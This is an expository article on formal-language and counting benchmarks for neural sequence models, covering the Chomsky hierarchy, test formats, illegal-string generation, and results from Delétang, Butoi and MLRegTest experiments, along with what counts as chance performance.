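# Formal-language and counting benchmarks for sequence models: what they measure and where they mislead

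## Formal languages and counting as tests of sequence models

A sequence model is a neural network that reads strings of symbols in order or writes them one symbol at a time. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Since about 1990, researchers have tested such networks on artificial languages with exactly known rules, such as strings of correctly balanced brackets, strings with equal runs of a's and b's, and strings with an odd number of 1s. In the related counting tests, the model must report how many symbols a string contains, not just whether that number is odd. Some experimenters train a small network from scratch on one such task, while others describe the task in words to an already trained language model. In both cases, they can work out the right answer for every possible input, which is rare in the study of neural networks.

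### Strings, grammars and automata

The terms below come from formal language theory, a branch of the theory of computation. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1}. A string is a finite, possibly empty, sequence of those symbols. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, defined by an exact rule. The strings have no meaning. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, stress that a "language" in this sense is only a set of legal strings.

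Most of the interesting sets contain infinitely many finite strings, so they can't be listed in full. A grammar defines such a set with a finite set of rewriting rules that produces every legal string and no others. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) gives a grammar for binary palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. In it, the placeholder P may become nothing, 0, 1, 0P0 or 1P1. Starting from P, one can write 0P0, then 01P10, then 01010.

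A recognizer reads a finished string and accepts or rejects it. The simplest recognizer is the finite automaton, whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. One state is the start, some are accepting, and a table gives the next state for each pair of current state and incoming symbol.

The automaton for parity needs two states, *even* and *odd*. It starts in *even*, switches states when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. It accepts a string if it ends in *odd*. On 1011 it moves to *odd*, stays there, returns to *even* and ends in *odd*, so it accepts. On 1001 it ends in *even* and rejects. Two states are enough for a string of any length because the automaton only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

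Papers define the parity language differently. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) uses the strings with an odd number of 1s, while *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) uses those with an even number. Switching which of the automaton's two states is accepting turns one version into the other, so the difficulty is the same.

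### The recurring test languages

A handful of languages turn up again and again.

| Language | Rule | Legal | Illegal | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | an odd number of 1s | `1011` | `1001` | two states |
| Majority | more 1s than 0s | `10110` | `1010` | one counter |
| a^n b^n | n a's, then exactly n b's | `aaabbb` | `aaabb` | one counter |
| a^n b^n c^n | n a's, then n b's, then n c's | `aabbcc` | `aabbc` | two counters |
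| Dyck-1 | balanced brackets of one kind | `(())()` | `())(` | one counter |
| Dyck-2 | balanced brackets of two kinds | `([])[]` | `([)]` | a stack |

No finite automaton can recognize a^n b^n, the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose an automaton with ten states could. There are eleven runs of a's of length 0 to 10, so two of them, say those of length three and seven, must leave the automaton in the same state. If three b's follow each run, the automaton must accept both strings or reject both, but only the first is in the language. The same argument applies to any finite number of states.

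A counter removes the problem. It is an integer with no upper limit that each incoming symbol raises or lowers by a fixed amount. For a^n b^n, the count goes up on a and down on b, a few states check that no a comes after a b, and the machine accepts if the count ends at zero. Dyck-1 works the same way with opening and closing brackets, except that the count must also never fall below zero, which rules out `())(`. For Majority, the count can go negative, and the machine accepts if it ends above zero. Sarrof and colleagues use two counters for a^n b^n c^n. Each a raises the first, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second.

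Counters are not enough to recognize Dyck-2. A machine with one counter for each kind of bracket would wrongly accept `([)]`, because the round brackets balance and so do the square ones. The language it recognizes is called Shuffle-Dyck-2. A correct recognizer has to store the order of the open brackets. After n opening brackets there are 2^n possible orders, but a fixed number of counters moving in fixed steps can take only polynomially many combinations of values. The natural memory for this is a stack, which returns the most recently added item first. The machine puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, removes the top one at each closing bracket, and checks that the two match.

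A recognizer doesn't need a stack if the depth of nesting is limited. With two kinds of bracket and at most three levels, only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different stack contents are possible, so fifteen states are enough. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad et al., 2024) tests this bounded version and classes it with the finite-state languages. A good score on "Dyck" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the strings had a depth limit.

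The last regular languages here are seven small ones that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The wording below follows *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018).

| No. | Rule | Legal | Illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | `111` | `110` |
| 2 | the pair 10, repeated | `1010` | `100` |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | `100` | `10` |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | `1001` | `10001` |
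| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | `0110` | `0111` |
| 6 | the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by a multiple of three | `11011` | `110` |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any run possibly empty | `0101` | `1010` |

None of the seven languages needs more than six states. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) notes that their definitions vary slightly between papers. These differences can change which strings are legal. For example, Sarrof and colleagues give language 5 as the strings with an even number of 01s and 10s, which makes the one-symbol string `0` legal, while the usual rule makes it illegal. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the languages also differ greatly in how common their legal strings are. Of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten, language 1 contains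 only one and language 5 contains 512.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed sorting grammars by the form of their rules, and each of his levels matches an automaton with a particular kind of memory. Regular languages, such as parity and Tomita's seven, need only a finite automaton. Context-free languages, such as a^n b^n, majority and the Dyck languages, also need a stack. Context-sensitive languages, such as a^n b^n c^n, need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere, with a length bounded by that of the input. The highest level contains the languages of the Turing machine, the general model of what is computable, whose tape has no bound. Each level contains those below it. The lowest boundary, between memory of a fixed size and memory that grows with the string, is the one that matters for most experiments on neural networks.

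Counter languages don't match the levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. The language a^n b^n c^n is a level above Dyck-2, yet two counters can handle it, while no number of counters can handle Dyck-2 in a single pass. Delétang and colleagues place the counter languages above the regular languages and within the context-sensitive ones, where they overlap only partly with the context-free ones. A low position in the hierarchy also doesn't mean that a task is easy. Fitch and Friederici point out that a finite automaton can handle the Manhattan phone book, because it is a finite list, though it is far beyond any human memory. The hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of memory they require, and whether it also ranks their difficulty for a neural network has to be tested by experiment.

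These distinctions depend on strings of unlimited length. Strobl and colleagues observe that a fixed maximum length makes every language finite, and a finite language is always regular because an automaton can store all its strings. An automaton with about five hundred states and no counter can recognize a^n b^n without error on all strings of up to 500 symbols, the limit in the tests of Delétang and colleagues. Fitch and Friederici grant that real brains and machines have finite memory, but they still defend the infinite idealization. They argue that people who lose track of deeply nested sentences fail much as a stack of limited depth would, and that a giant table of states models this poorly. When a trained network passes a test of limited length, there is the same choice between describing it as a table of states and describing it as a more general mechanism with limited memory.

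### The networks under test

Four types of network account for most of the experiments. The simple recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state. Merrill and Tsilivis write the update as

$$h_{i+1} = \tanh(U h_i + V x_{i+1}),$$

where x stands for the incoming symbol and training sets the weights U and V. The function tanh squeezes every entry to between −1 and 1, and in practice these networks behave much like finite automata. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a memory cell, with learned gates that control what goes in and what stays. The cell's values can keep growing, so it can serve as a set of counters.

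The transformer, the architecture of most large language models, has no running state. At each layer every position takes a weighted average over other positions, an operation called attention. Averaging by itself ignores order, so builders add positional encodings, numbers that mark where in the string each symbol stands. State-space models return to a running state but simplify the update. In the notation of Sarrof and colleagues it is

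$$h_t = A(x_t) \circ h_{t-1} + B(x_t),$$

which multiplies each entry of the old state by a gate A and adds an increment B, both computed from the current symbol. This form permits fast parallel training. Mamba is a well-known example. With A fixed at 1 and B at plus or minus 1, the state is a counter.

### Expressivity and inductive bias

Expressivity is what an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. For example, a state-space model can track parity with a state that is a single number. The state starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by a gate, which is −1 when the symbol is 1 and +1 when it is 0, so the state's sign gives the parity at any length. But Mamba's gates are never negative, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that under this restriction, with finite-precision numbers, no setting of the weights lets the model recognize parity at all lengths, so more training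 cannot help.

Most failures are not explained by a theorem showing that the architecture cannot do the task. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, but a model that can express a solution may still fail to learn it. Their survey includes a hand-built transformer that recognizes parity with suitable positional encodings, so the right weights exist for at least that design. It also cites experiments in which trained transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

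The rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favor some of the many rules that fit its training data over others. Delétang and colleagues give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. Similarly, for a network trained on a^n b^n with n up to 20, both "equal numbers of a's and b's" and "equal numbers, and never more than 20 of each" fit the data perfectly. Which one it learns depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the initial weights. The experimenter's preference for the first rule affects the outcome only if it is built into one of these.

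### Why researchers use artificial languages

*Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (Avcu, Shibata and Heinz, 2017) gives the classic reasons for testing sequence models on formal languages. The experimenter knows the grammar and can generate as much training and test data as the experiment requires. A short program can label each string without error. The experimenter can also adjust difficulty one feature at a time, for example by lengthening the strings or adding a second kind of bracket. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (2019) adds that the experimenter can control the statistics of the data, which no collection of natural text allows. The experiments also require few resources, and in the early days of neural networks they were the only feasible ones.

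Avcu and colleagues, for example, used such control to compare how networks learn local and long-distance rules. They built six languages in two matched groups. Three banned certain blocks of adjacent symbols, as Tomita's number 4 bans 000, and the other three banned certain symbols from following one another in a given order at any distance. The LSTMs did worse on the long-distance group than on the local one, and simple recurrent networks beat them on the hardest long-distance language, contrary to the common view that LSTMs cope with long-distance dependencies and simple recurrent networks do not. The researchers then tested whether the data were sufficient to determine each rule, a check that would be impossible with English, by running a grammar-learning algorithm guaranteed to find any regular language given enough data. The data were sufficient in almost all of the long-distance experiments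 but in only a third of the local ones, so some of the poor local scores may reflect a lack of data.

Formal languages also let researchers compare experiments with theorems. A theorem about finite automata or counters holds for every string, and an experiment on the same language can show whether training achieves what the theorem allows. Researchers still use this approach, both in large benchmark suites and in newer tools. *SymSeqBench* (2025) generates sequences from formal grammars for research on machines and human cognition, and the sampler in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) fixes how often a chosen symbol or transition occurs.

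### From scores to claims

Researchers infer from a high score on these tests that the network has learned the rule. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols, tested them on longer ones, and called success on the longer strings "strong evidence that the network has learned the 'correct' algorithm". They also concede that they cannot strictly claim success at arbitrary length, because they tested only up to a maximum length and did not extract the automata inside their networks.

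The other inference is from a low score to the claim that the architecture cannot do the task. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a workshop report, gives a cautious version: if an architecture fails on a phenomenon despite plentiful synthetic data, "we may be justified in being pessimistic" about its chances with natural language. Saying that the architecture cannot do the task is a much stronger claim, because it covers all possible weights, while a failed training run tests only the weights that training visited. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own failures, where a working configuration may exist that they "were simply unable to find".

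## How a language is turned into a test

To test a network on a formal language, an experimenter has to decide what the network reads, what it must answer and how to score the answer. Most experiments use one of four formats. The format affects what a network can learn from its data, and sometimes which architecture performs best.

### Four formats

In recognition, the network reads a complete string and outputs one number, the probability p that the string is legal. It accepts the string if p is at least one half. The training penalty is −log p on a legal string and −log(1 − p) on an illegal one, so the training set must contain both kinds.

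In next-symbol prediction, the network reads a legal string one symbol at a time and, after each prefix u, names every symbol that could come next. Butoi and colleagues write the correct answer for a language L as

$$\mathrm{Next}_L(u) = \{s : usv \in L \text{ for some string } v\} \cup \{\text{END} : u \in L\}.$$

A symbol s is in the set if at least one legal string begins with u followed by s. The end marker is in the set if u is a complete legal string.

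In language modelling, the network spreads probability over the possible next symbols, including the end marker. The penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the string's probability, so a language model defines a probability distribution over strings.

In transduction, the network reads an input string and must write the one output string that belongs to it.

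The table shows the string `aabb` from a^n b^n under each format. Here n is at least 1, and for language modelling the experimenter draws n from 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability.

| Format | The network reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | `aabb` | legal |
| Next-symbol prediction | `aabb`, symbol by symbol | {a}, {a, b}, {a, b}, {b}, {END} |
| Language modelling | `aabb`, symbol by symbol | a: 1; then a: 2/3, b: 1/3; then a: 1/2, b: 1/2; then b: 1; then END: 1 |
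| Transduction | `aa` | `bb` |

An experimenter could also ask for a single "yes" after `aabb`, which makes recognition a special case of transduction with a one-symbol output. Padding can change what a task tests. Delétang and colleagues pad every input with one blank for each symbol of the required output. With that padding, turning `aa` into `bb` would no longer test counting, because the network could write a b at each blank. Neither they nor Butoi and colleagues include a^n b^n among their tasks.

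### What each format gives the learner

A recognizer gets one bit from the string `aabb`. Next-symbol prediction gives fifteen, because the network judges three candidate symbols (a, b and END) after each of five prefixes. Butoi and colleagues suggest that one bit may be too little because the network must use it to learn to coordinate many internal steps. They add that the error signal starts at the last symbol and, in a recurrent network, tends to shrink or grow out of control on its way back to the first.

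Next-symbol labels also carry information about strings that the network never saw. If a network is trained on a^n b^n with n up to 20, the correct label after twenty a's is {a, b}, because the string with 21 of each is legal even though it is missing from the training data. This label rules out the rule that caps n at 20. Language modelling on the same strings favours the capped rule, because b always follows twenty a's in the training data, so the model that fits the data best gives a twenty-first a zero probability.

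For parity, the next-symbol labels give the network even more information, because they reveal the running parity after every symbol. Either digit can always come next, but the end marker is legal exactly when the prefix has an odd number of 1s. When Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on parity by recognition alone, none of the twenty runs scored above 55% on strings of up to 500 symbols. With next-symbol labels added, some runs scored 100%. The extra labels don't always help, though. Across all the languages and architectures they tested, recognition alone most often gave the best results, and adding language modelling lowered the LSTM's average on parity from 70.5% to 49.4% in one set of runs.

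Delétang and colleagues considered the other three formats before choosing transduction. Recognition needs illegal strings, and they knew of no general recipe for producing a sufficient finite set of them. They objected to language modelling because the right probabilities depend on the lengths in the training data. For example, in palindromes over a and b, only an a can follow a first a if the length is two, but a and b are equally likely to follow it if the length is three. A model tested on new lengths cannot determine which probabilities apply unless it is given the length. Next-symbol sets avoid this problem, but they are an unusual target in machine learning because models normally predict one symbol. Delétang and colleagues therefore kept only positions with exactly one correct continuation, which gives transduction.

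### Comparing probabilities instead of accuracies

Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, object to scoring language models by accuracy. A language model is a probability distribution and a formal language is a set, so any accuracy score requires treating the model as a classifier. One common method is to check whether the model gives every legal continuation enough probability. Another is to consider only the model's most probable symbol.

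Their alternative starts from a probabilistic finite automaton, which attaches a probability to each transition and to stopping in each state. The automaton thus defines a distribution p of its own. They train a language model q on strings drawn from p and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = H(p, q) - H(p),$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The cross-entropy H(p, q) is the average of −log q over strings from p, and the researchers estimate it from a sample. They compute the entropy H(p) exactly from the automaton.

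A model can get a perfect accuracy score while assigning the wrong probabilities. Suppose p gives one third each to `ab`, `aabb` and `aaabbb`, while the model gives them one half, one quarter and one quarter. The model has the right set of strings and the right legal continuations after every prefix, so its set-based score is perfect, but the divergence is about 0.08 bits.

Borenstein and colleagues generated 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and equally varied alphabets, drew 20,000 strings from each and trained about 15,000 recurrent and transformer language models. Two properties strongly predicted how far a model diverged from its automaton: the average length of the strings and the rank of the automaton, which membership tests don't measure. If the states' next-symbol scores are written as the columns of a matrix, the rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so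 that none is a linear combination of the others. The researchers prove that a neural language model needs a hidden state with at least that many entries to match the automaton exactly. In this formal setting every string has a positive probability, so every string belongs to the language and a membership test would have nothing to distinguish.

However, the divergence shows how well a model has matched a distribution, and is poorly suited to testing whether it has learned a rule that extends to longer strings, as most formal-language experiments aim to do. It weights each string by its probability under p, so strings much longer than the typical ones hardly count. If p stops at n = 3, a model can reach a divergence of zero only by giving `aaaabbbb` no probability, even though the string follows the rule.

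### The reference experiment

In the best-known experiment in this area, Delétang and colleagues wrote fifteen transduction tasks, trained networks on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on longer inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. Each of the million training steps used 128 newly generated strings of one randomly chosen length, so there was no fixed training set. A network's score is the share of output symbols it gets right, averaged over all the test lengths, so partly correct outputs receive partial credit.

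"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" reports on 20,910 trained models. About 6,300 of them produced the results in the main table, and the rest were for side experiments on larger transformers, other architectures and other ways of writing the output. The search was uneven, with 30 simple recurrent networks and 30 LSTMs per task but 150 transformers, because the transformers were tried with five kinds of positional encoding.

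Two of the five architectures in the main table are simple recurrent networks with an external memory. The Stack-RNN can push an item onto a stack, pop one off or leave the stack alone. Gradient descent needs differentiable operations, so the network applies a weighted mixture of the three. The Tape-RNN writes to a tape, moves along it one cell at a time, and can jump by the length of the input. Each result below is the best run's accuracy as a percentage, and Delétang and colleagues count 90 or more as success. Random guessing scores about 50, or about 20 where there are five possible answers, as in the arithmetic tasks, Cycle Navigation and Bucket Sort.

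| Level | Task: what the network must output | RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Even Pairs: whether the first and last symbols match | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| | Modular Arithmetic (Simple): a sum without brackets, modulo 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.2 | 100.0 |
| | Parity Check: whether the number of b's is even | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
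| | Cycle Navigation: the final position on a ring of five | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Context-free | Stack Manipulation: a stack after a list of operations | 56.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| | Reverse String: the input backwards | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| | Modular Arithmetic: a sum with brackets, modulo 5 | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 | 59.2 |
| | Solve Equation: the unknown in such a sum | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 25.7 | 67.8 |
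| Context-sensitive | Duplicate String: the input twice | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| | Missing Duplicate: the hidden symbol in a doubled string | 52.3 | 55.2 | 100.0 | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| | Odds First: odd positions, then even ones | 51.0 | 51.9 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| | Binary Addition: the sum of two binary numbers | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| | Binary Multiplication: the product of two binary numbers | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
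| | Compute Sqrt: the square root, rounded down | 54.3 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 57.5 |
| | Bucket Sort: the input in sorted order | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |

The three recurrent designs without gates match the Chomsky hierarchy well. The simple recurrent network solves the regular tasks, the Stack-RNN adds most of the context-free ones, and the Tape-RNN adds most of the context-sensitive ones. The exceptions have plausible causes. For example, the number of steps needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their length, and none of these networks has that many steps available.

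LSTMs and transformers fit the hierarchy less well. Both solve Bucket Sort, which is context-sensitive but needs only five counters, one for each symbol. The transformer fails three of the four regular tasks. It does best on tasks where order matters little, such as sorting, or where only two positions matter, such as Even Pairs.

Even within transduction, the way a network writes its output can change its results. In the main experiment, the networks fill in blanks and never read their own answers. Delétang and colleagues repeated the eight tasks that have longer outputs in autoregressive form, where the network reads each symbol it has written before writing the next. The recurrent networks scored much as before, but the transformer rose from 52.8% to 100% on Duplicate String and fell from 91.9% to 40.4% on Bucket Sort. The paper's conclusion still gives duplicating a string as an example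 of what transformers cannot do on much longer inputs, though this is true only of the fill-in-the-blanks version.

### Recognition on the same tasks

Butoi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the Chomsky hierarchy concerns recognizers, so experiments on string-to-string functions provide evidence about a hierarchy of functions instead, which theorists understand less well. Delétang and colleagues concede that theirs is, strictly speaking, a hierarchy of transduction tasks, but reply that the machines are the same, with an output attached to each transition.

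In Reverse String, for example, the possible inputs and the possible outputs each form the set of all binary strings, which is regular. Only the mapping between them requires a stack. Butoi and colleagues build a comparable recognition task from strings such as `001#100`, in which the part after the marker must be the reverse of the part before it. The network now has to check an answer instead of producing one, and it also has to detect malformed strings. The objection has less force for the seven of the fifteen tasks that have one-symbol answers. Parity Check and Even Pairs are already recognition tasks, because the network reads a string and answers yes or no.

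Butoi and colleagues built FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), a benchmark of eighteen languages. Most correspond to tasks in the earlier experiment, and the additions include Majority, repetitions of the pair 01, and the bounded version of Dyck-2. The researchers trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers of about 64,000 weights each on a fixed set of 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols.

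Butoi and colleagues also tried to separate inductive bias from expressivity by changing the validation set, the held-out strings used during training to adjust the learning rate, decide when to stop and choose which version of the network to keep. In one condition, these strings have up to 40 symbols, so training gives no information about how to treat longer ones, and the result depends on the network's inductive bias. In the other, which they treat as a test of expressivity, the strings have up to 80 symbols, so training can favor a version that works beyond the training range.

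The published columns also summarize runs differently, which makes them hard to compare directly. The inductive-bias column gives the average of ten runs, while the expressivity column gives the best of forty. With the training objective and the averaging held fixed, longer validation strings have no consistent effect. Switching from short to long validation strings lowers the LSTM's average on parity from 90% to 75% when it is trained with next-symbol labels, but raises its average on Even Pairs from 83% to 90% when it is trained on recognition alone. Much of the gap between the columns therefore probably comes from picking the best run.

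A low score in the expressivity column also does not show that an architecture lacks a solution. The best transformer reached 82% on the bounded bracket language, although, as Butoi and colleagues note, earlier work had proved that transformers can recognize such languages. Their positive results are clearer. In their best runs, recurrent networks and LSTMs solved most of the regular languages perfectly or almost perfectly. Majority was the only non-regular language on which any architecture reached 100%.

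### How to make an illegal string

A recognition test depends heavily on its illegal strings. The simplest way to generate them is to draw symbols at random. This works well for parity, since about half of all random strings are illegal and they look just like the legal ones. It works badly for a^n b^n, because only one of the roughly one trillion strings of 40 a's and b's is legal, and nearly all the others have a b before an a. A network can reject those by checking the order of the symbols, without comparing the two counts.

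To get harder examples, Butoi and colleagues draw a random string only half the time and otherwise edit a legal one. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol at a random position. The number of edits follows a geometric distribution with parameter one half, so small numbers are the most common. An edited string can still be legal, so a program checks each one and tries again if it is. The method needs only a way to generate legal strings and a way to test membership, so it works for almost any language. It fails when illegal strings are so rare that the program hardly ever finds one.

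The edit distance of a string is the smallest number of edits that would make it legal. The number of edits made is only an upper limit on this distance, because a later edit can undo an earlier one. Butoi and colleagues plotted a transformer's error against edit distance for two languages, the repeated pair 01 and bounded brackets. The error was highest on strings one or two edits from a legal one, even though the training set contained many of these.

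A small edit distance does not guarantee a good test of the rule, however. Deleting the last symbol of `aaabbb` leaves `aaabb`, which a network can reject only by comparing the counts. Replacing the first symbol gives `baabbb`, which is also one edit away, but a network can reject it without counting because a `b` comes before an `a`. Designers still have to ask which edits break the property they want to test, because edit distance only measures how similar two strings look.

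### Where the two experiments disagree

The table below gives the averages from the two experiments, in percent. The left-hand columns show the means over random starting weights from the main experiment of Delétang and colleagues. The right-hand columns show the inductive-bias averages of Butoi and colleagues. One experiment scores output symbols and the other scores yes-or-no decisions, so it is more useful to compare the order of the architectures within each experiment than the numbers across them.

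| Task | Delétang: RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Butoi: RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 60 | 83 | 99 |
| Parity | 95.5 | 100.0 | 50.4 | 71 | 90 | 56 |
| Cycle Navigation | 100.0 | 90.0 | 33.9 | 93 | 90 | 84 |
| Stack Manipulation | 54.5 | 58.1 | 51.1 | 84 | 75 | 66 |
| Reversal | 60.4 | 59.5 | 56.1 | 70 | 74 | 64 |
| Odds First | 50.4 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 79 | 67 | 59 |
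| Binary Addition | 49.5 | 54.8 | 51.7 | 74 | 74 | 64 |
| Bucket Sort | 22.5 | 79.4 | 35.7 | 84 | 69 | 63 |

Transformers do poorly on parity in both experiments. On Even Pairs, the recurrent networks do better in the first experiment and the transformer does better in the second. Butoi and colleagues say that transformers struggled with the task in the earlier experiment. That is true of their average score, 67.7% with a standard deviation of 15.2 points, but the best transformer scored 96.4% and counts as a success in the main table. In FLaRe, the best runs of all three architectures scored 100%. Both experiments therefore show that each architecture can learn Even Pairs, but their results differ on how reliably it does so.

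The difference between transduction and recognition is unlikely to be the cause, because Even Pairs has a yes-or-no answer in both. The experiments differed in many other ways. Delétang and colleagues used recurrent networks with one layer and a practically unlimited supply of fresh strings. Butoi and colleagues used five layers, 10,000 fixed strings, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When trained on recognition alone, the simple recurrent networks they selected classified only about 55% of their training strings correctly. Because these networks had not learned their training data, they provide no evidence about how the architecture generalizes to longer strings. With next-symbol labels added, some runs of the same architecture solved the task at every tested length.

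Other differences in ranking matter less than they seem to. On Stack Manipulation, Butoi and colleagues report the same ranking as the earlier work. Their ranking matches the autoregressive version of the earlier experiment, but in the main version the LSTM is ahead of the simple recurrent network. All three architectures failed the task in the main version, with averages within seven points of one another, so their order is weak evidence of their relative abilities.

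The most instructive difference between FLaRe's results and earlier ones is on Cycle Navigation. In FLaRe, a legal string is a series of moves around five positions numbered 0 to 4, starting at 0, followed by the digit of the final position, as in `>>=<1`. The best run of every architecture scored 93%, and most of the networks scored about 93% even on their own training strings. Their errors were on illegal strings with the right format but the wrong final digit. Larger networks, more training data and more near-miss strings did not help. Recurrent networks and LSTMs had reached 100% on the earlier version of the task, in which they only had to output the digit. Butoi and colleagues suggest that also having to check the format may explain the difference.

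The mix of illegal strings suggests a simpler explanation for the number, which is that the network may be checking only the format. If every edited string receives at least one edit, roughly one illegal string in seven is a proper series of moves with the wrong digit at the end. The others mostly have digits among the moves or no digit at the end. A network that accepted every well-formed string and did no navigation would be wrong only on that seventh of the illegal half, about 7% of the test. It would score about 93%, which could be mistaken for near success at navigation.

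One transformer exceeded this level on short strings. It was trained with next-symbol labels, which include the digit of the current position after every prefix of moves. It scored 98% on its training strings and 99% on new strings of up to 40 symbols, but 77% on the long test.

### Near misses at scale

FLaRe combines results on random and edited strings into a single score. In *MLRegTest* (2024), van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues report the two separately. Their benchmark covers 1,800 regular languages in sixteen classes, with alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 symbols. They chose the languages deliberately because random generation gave little variety. When they built automata at random, about 88% of the resulting languages were, like Tomita's language 4, of one very simple kind, defined by a finite list of forbidden blocks.

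They also chose the strings so that all legal strings of a given length are equally likely to be selected, as are all illegal ones. A more obvious method would walk through the automaton and choose among the available transitions with equal probability. Suppose the language is all strings over 64 letters that contain `aa` somewhere. At any given point in the walk, `aa` has about one chance in 4,096 of appearing. Usually it has not appeared by the time the string is nearly complete, and then the only transitions left are those that add it. Almost every legal string would therefore end in `aa`, and a network could succeed by looking at the last two symbols. FLaRe also starts with equal probabilities at each state, but it adjusts them for the length of the whole string, so `aa` is not concentrated at the end. Its strings are still not equally likely, because it favors those that pass through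 states with few options.

The near-miss tests in MLRegTest consist of pairs of strings, one legal and one illegal, that differ by a single edit. A network that gives the same answer for both strings in every pair scores exactly 50%, however well it rejects random strings. Van der Poel and colleagues trained 21,600 networks on strings of 20 to 29 symbols, using simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and transformers. Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

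| Length of test strings | Random strings | Near-miss pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 symbols | 94.4 | 78.1 |
| 31 to 50 symbols | 88.8 | 73.4 |

Near misses lowered scores by about 16 points, and longer strings by about 5. Scores dropped in all four architectures, with transformers falling from 96.1% on short random strings to 69.0% on long near-miss pairs. The comparison understates how much length can matter, because the long strings are less than twice as long as the longest training strings, while Delétang and colleagues tested at more than twelve times the maximum training length. Even so, a network that scores 94% on random strings of familiar length may have learned something much looser than the rule. Van der Poel and colleagues conclude that good results on random test strings can mislead researchers into believing a network has generalized correctly.

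The hardest languages in MLRegTest are those that require counting modulo a fixed number, as parity does. Delétang and colleagues had found such counting easy for recurrent networks. Van der Poel and colleagues suggest that short training strings may explain the difference. Delétang and colleagues included strings of a single symbol, where that symbol's effect on the answer is easy to see, while MLRegTest has no training string shorter than 20. FLaRe's training set also includes short strings, and some simple recurrent networks trained on it learned parity perfectly, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Even without short strings, a GRU trained on only 1,000 strings scored 99.96% on long near-miss pairs for one MLRegTest language, which consists of strings from a 16-letter alphabet with an even number of a's. The transformer scored 80.92%, and the LSTM and the simple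 recurrent network did no better than guessing.

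## What counts as chance

The chance level of a test is the score of a stated strategy that does not use the rule being tested. At least five such strategies are called chance, and their scores on the same test can differ widely. Saying that a network did "no better than guessing" is therefore incomplete without specifying how the guesser works.

| Baseline | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | choose among the possible answers with equal probability | 50% on a yes-or-no test, 20% with five possible answers |
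| Commonest answer | always give the answer that is right most often | 99.9% on a* over all strings of length ten |
| Length or format | check only the string's length or whether it is well formed | about 93% on Cycle Navigation in FLaRe |
| Training range | follow the rule at the lengths seen in training and guess at all others | 54% on parity in FLaRe |
| Random weights | use a network in which most or all of the weights are random numbers | 92% on one test of balanced brackets |

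A network trained on a*, the language of strings that contain only a's, might be tested on all 1,024 strings of ten a's and b's, only one of which is legal. Uniform guessing scores 50% on average, while a program that rejects every string without reading it scores 1,023 out of 1,024. Using equal numbers of legal and illegal strings, or averaging the accuracy on each kind, lowers that program's score to 50%.

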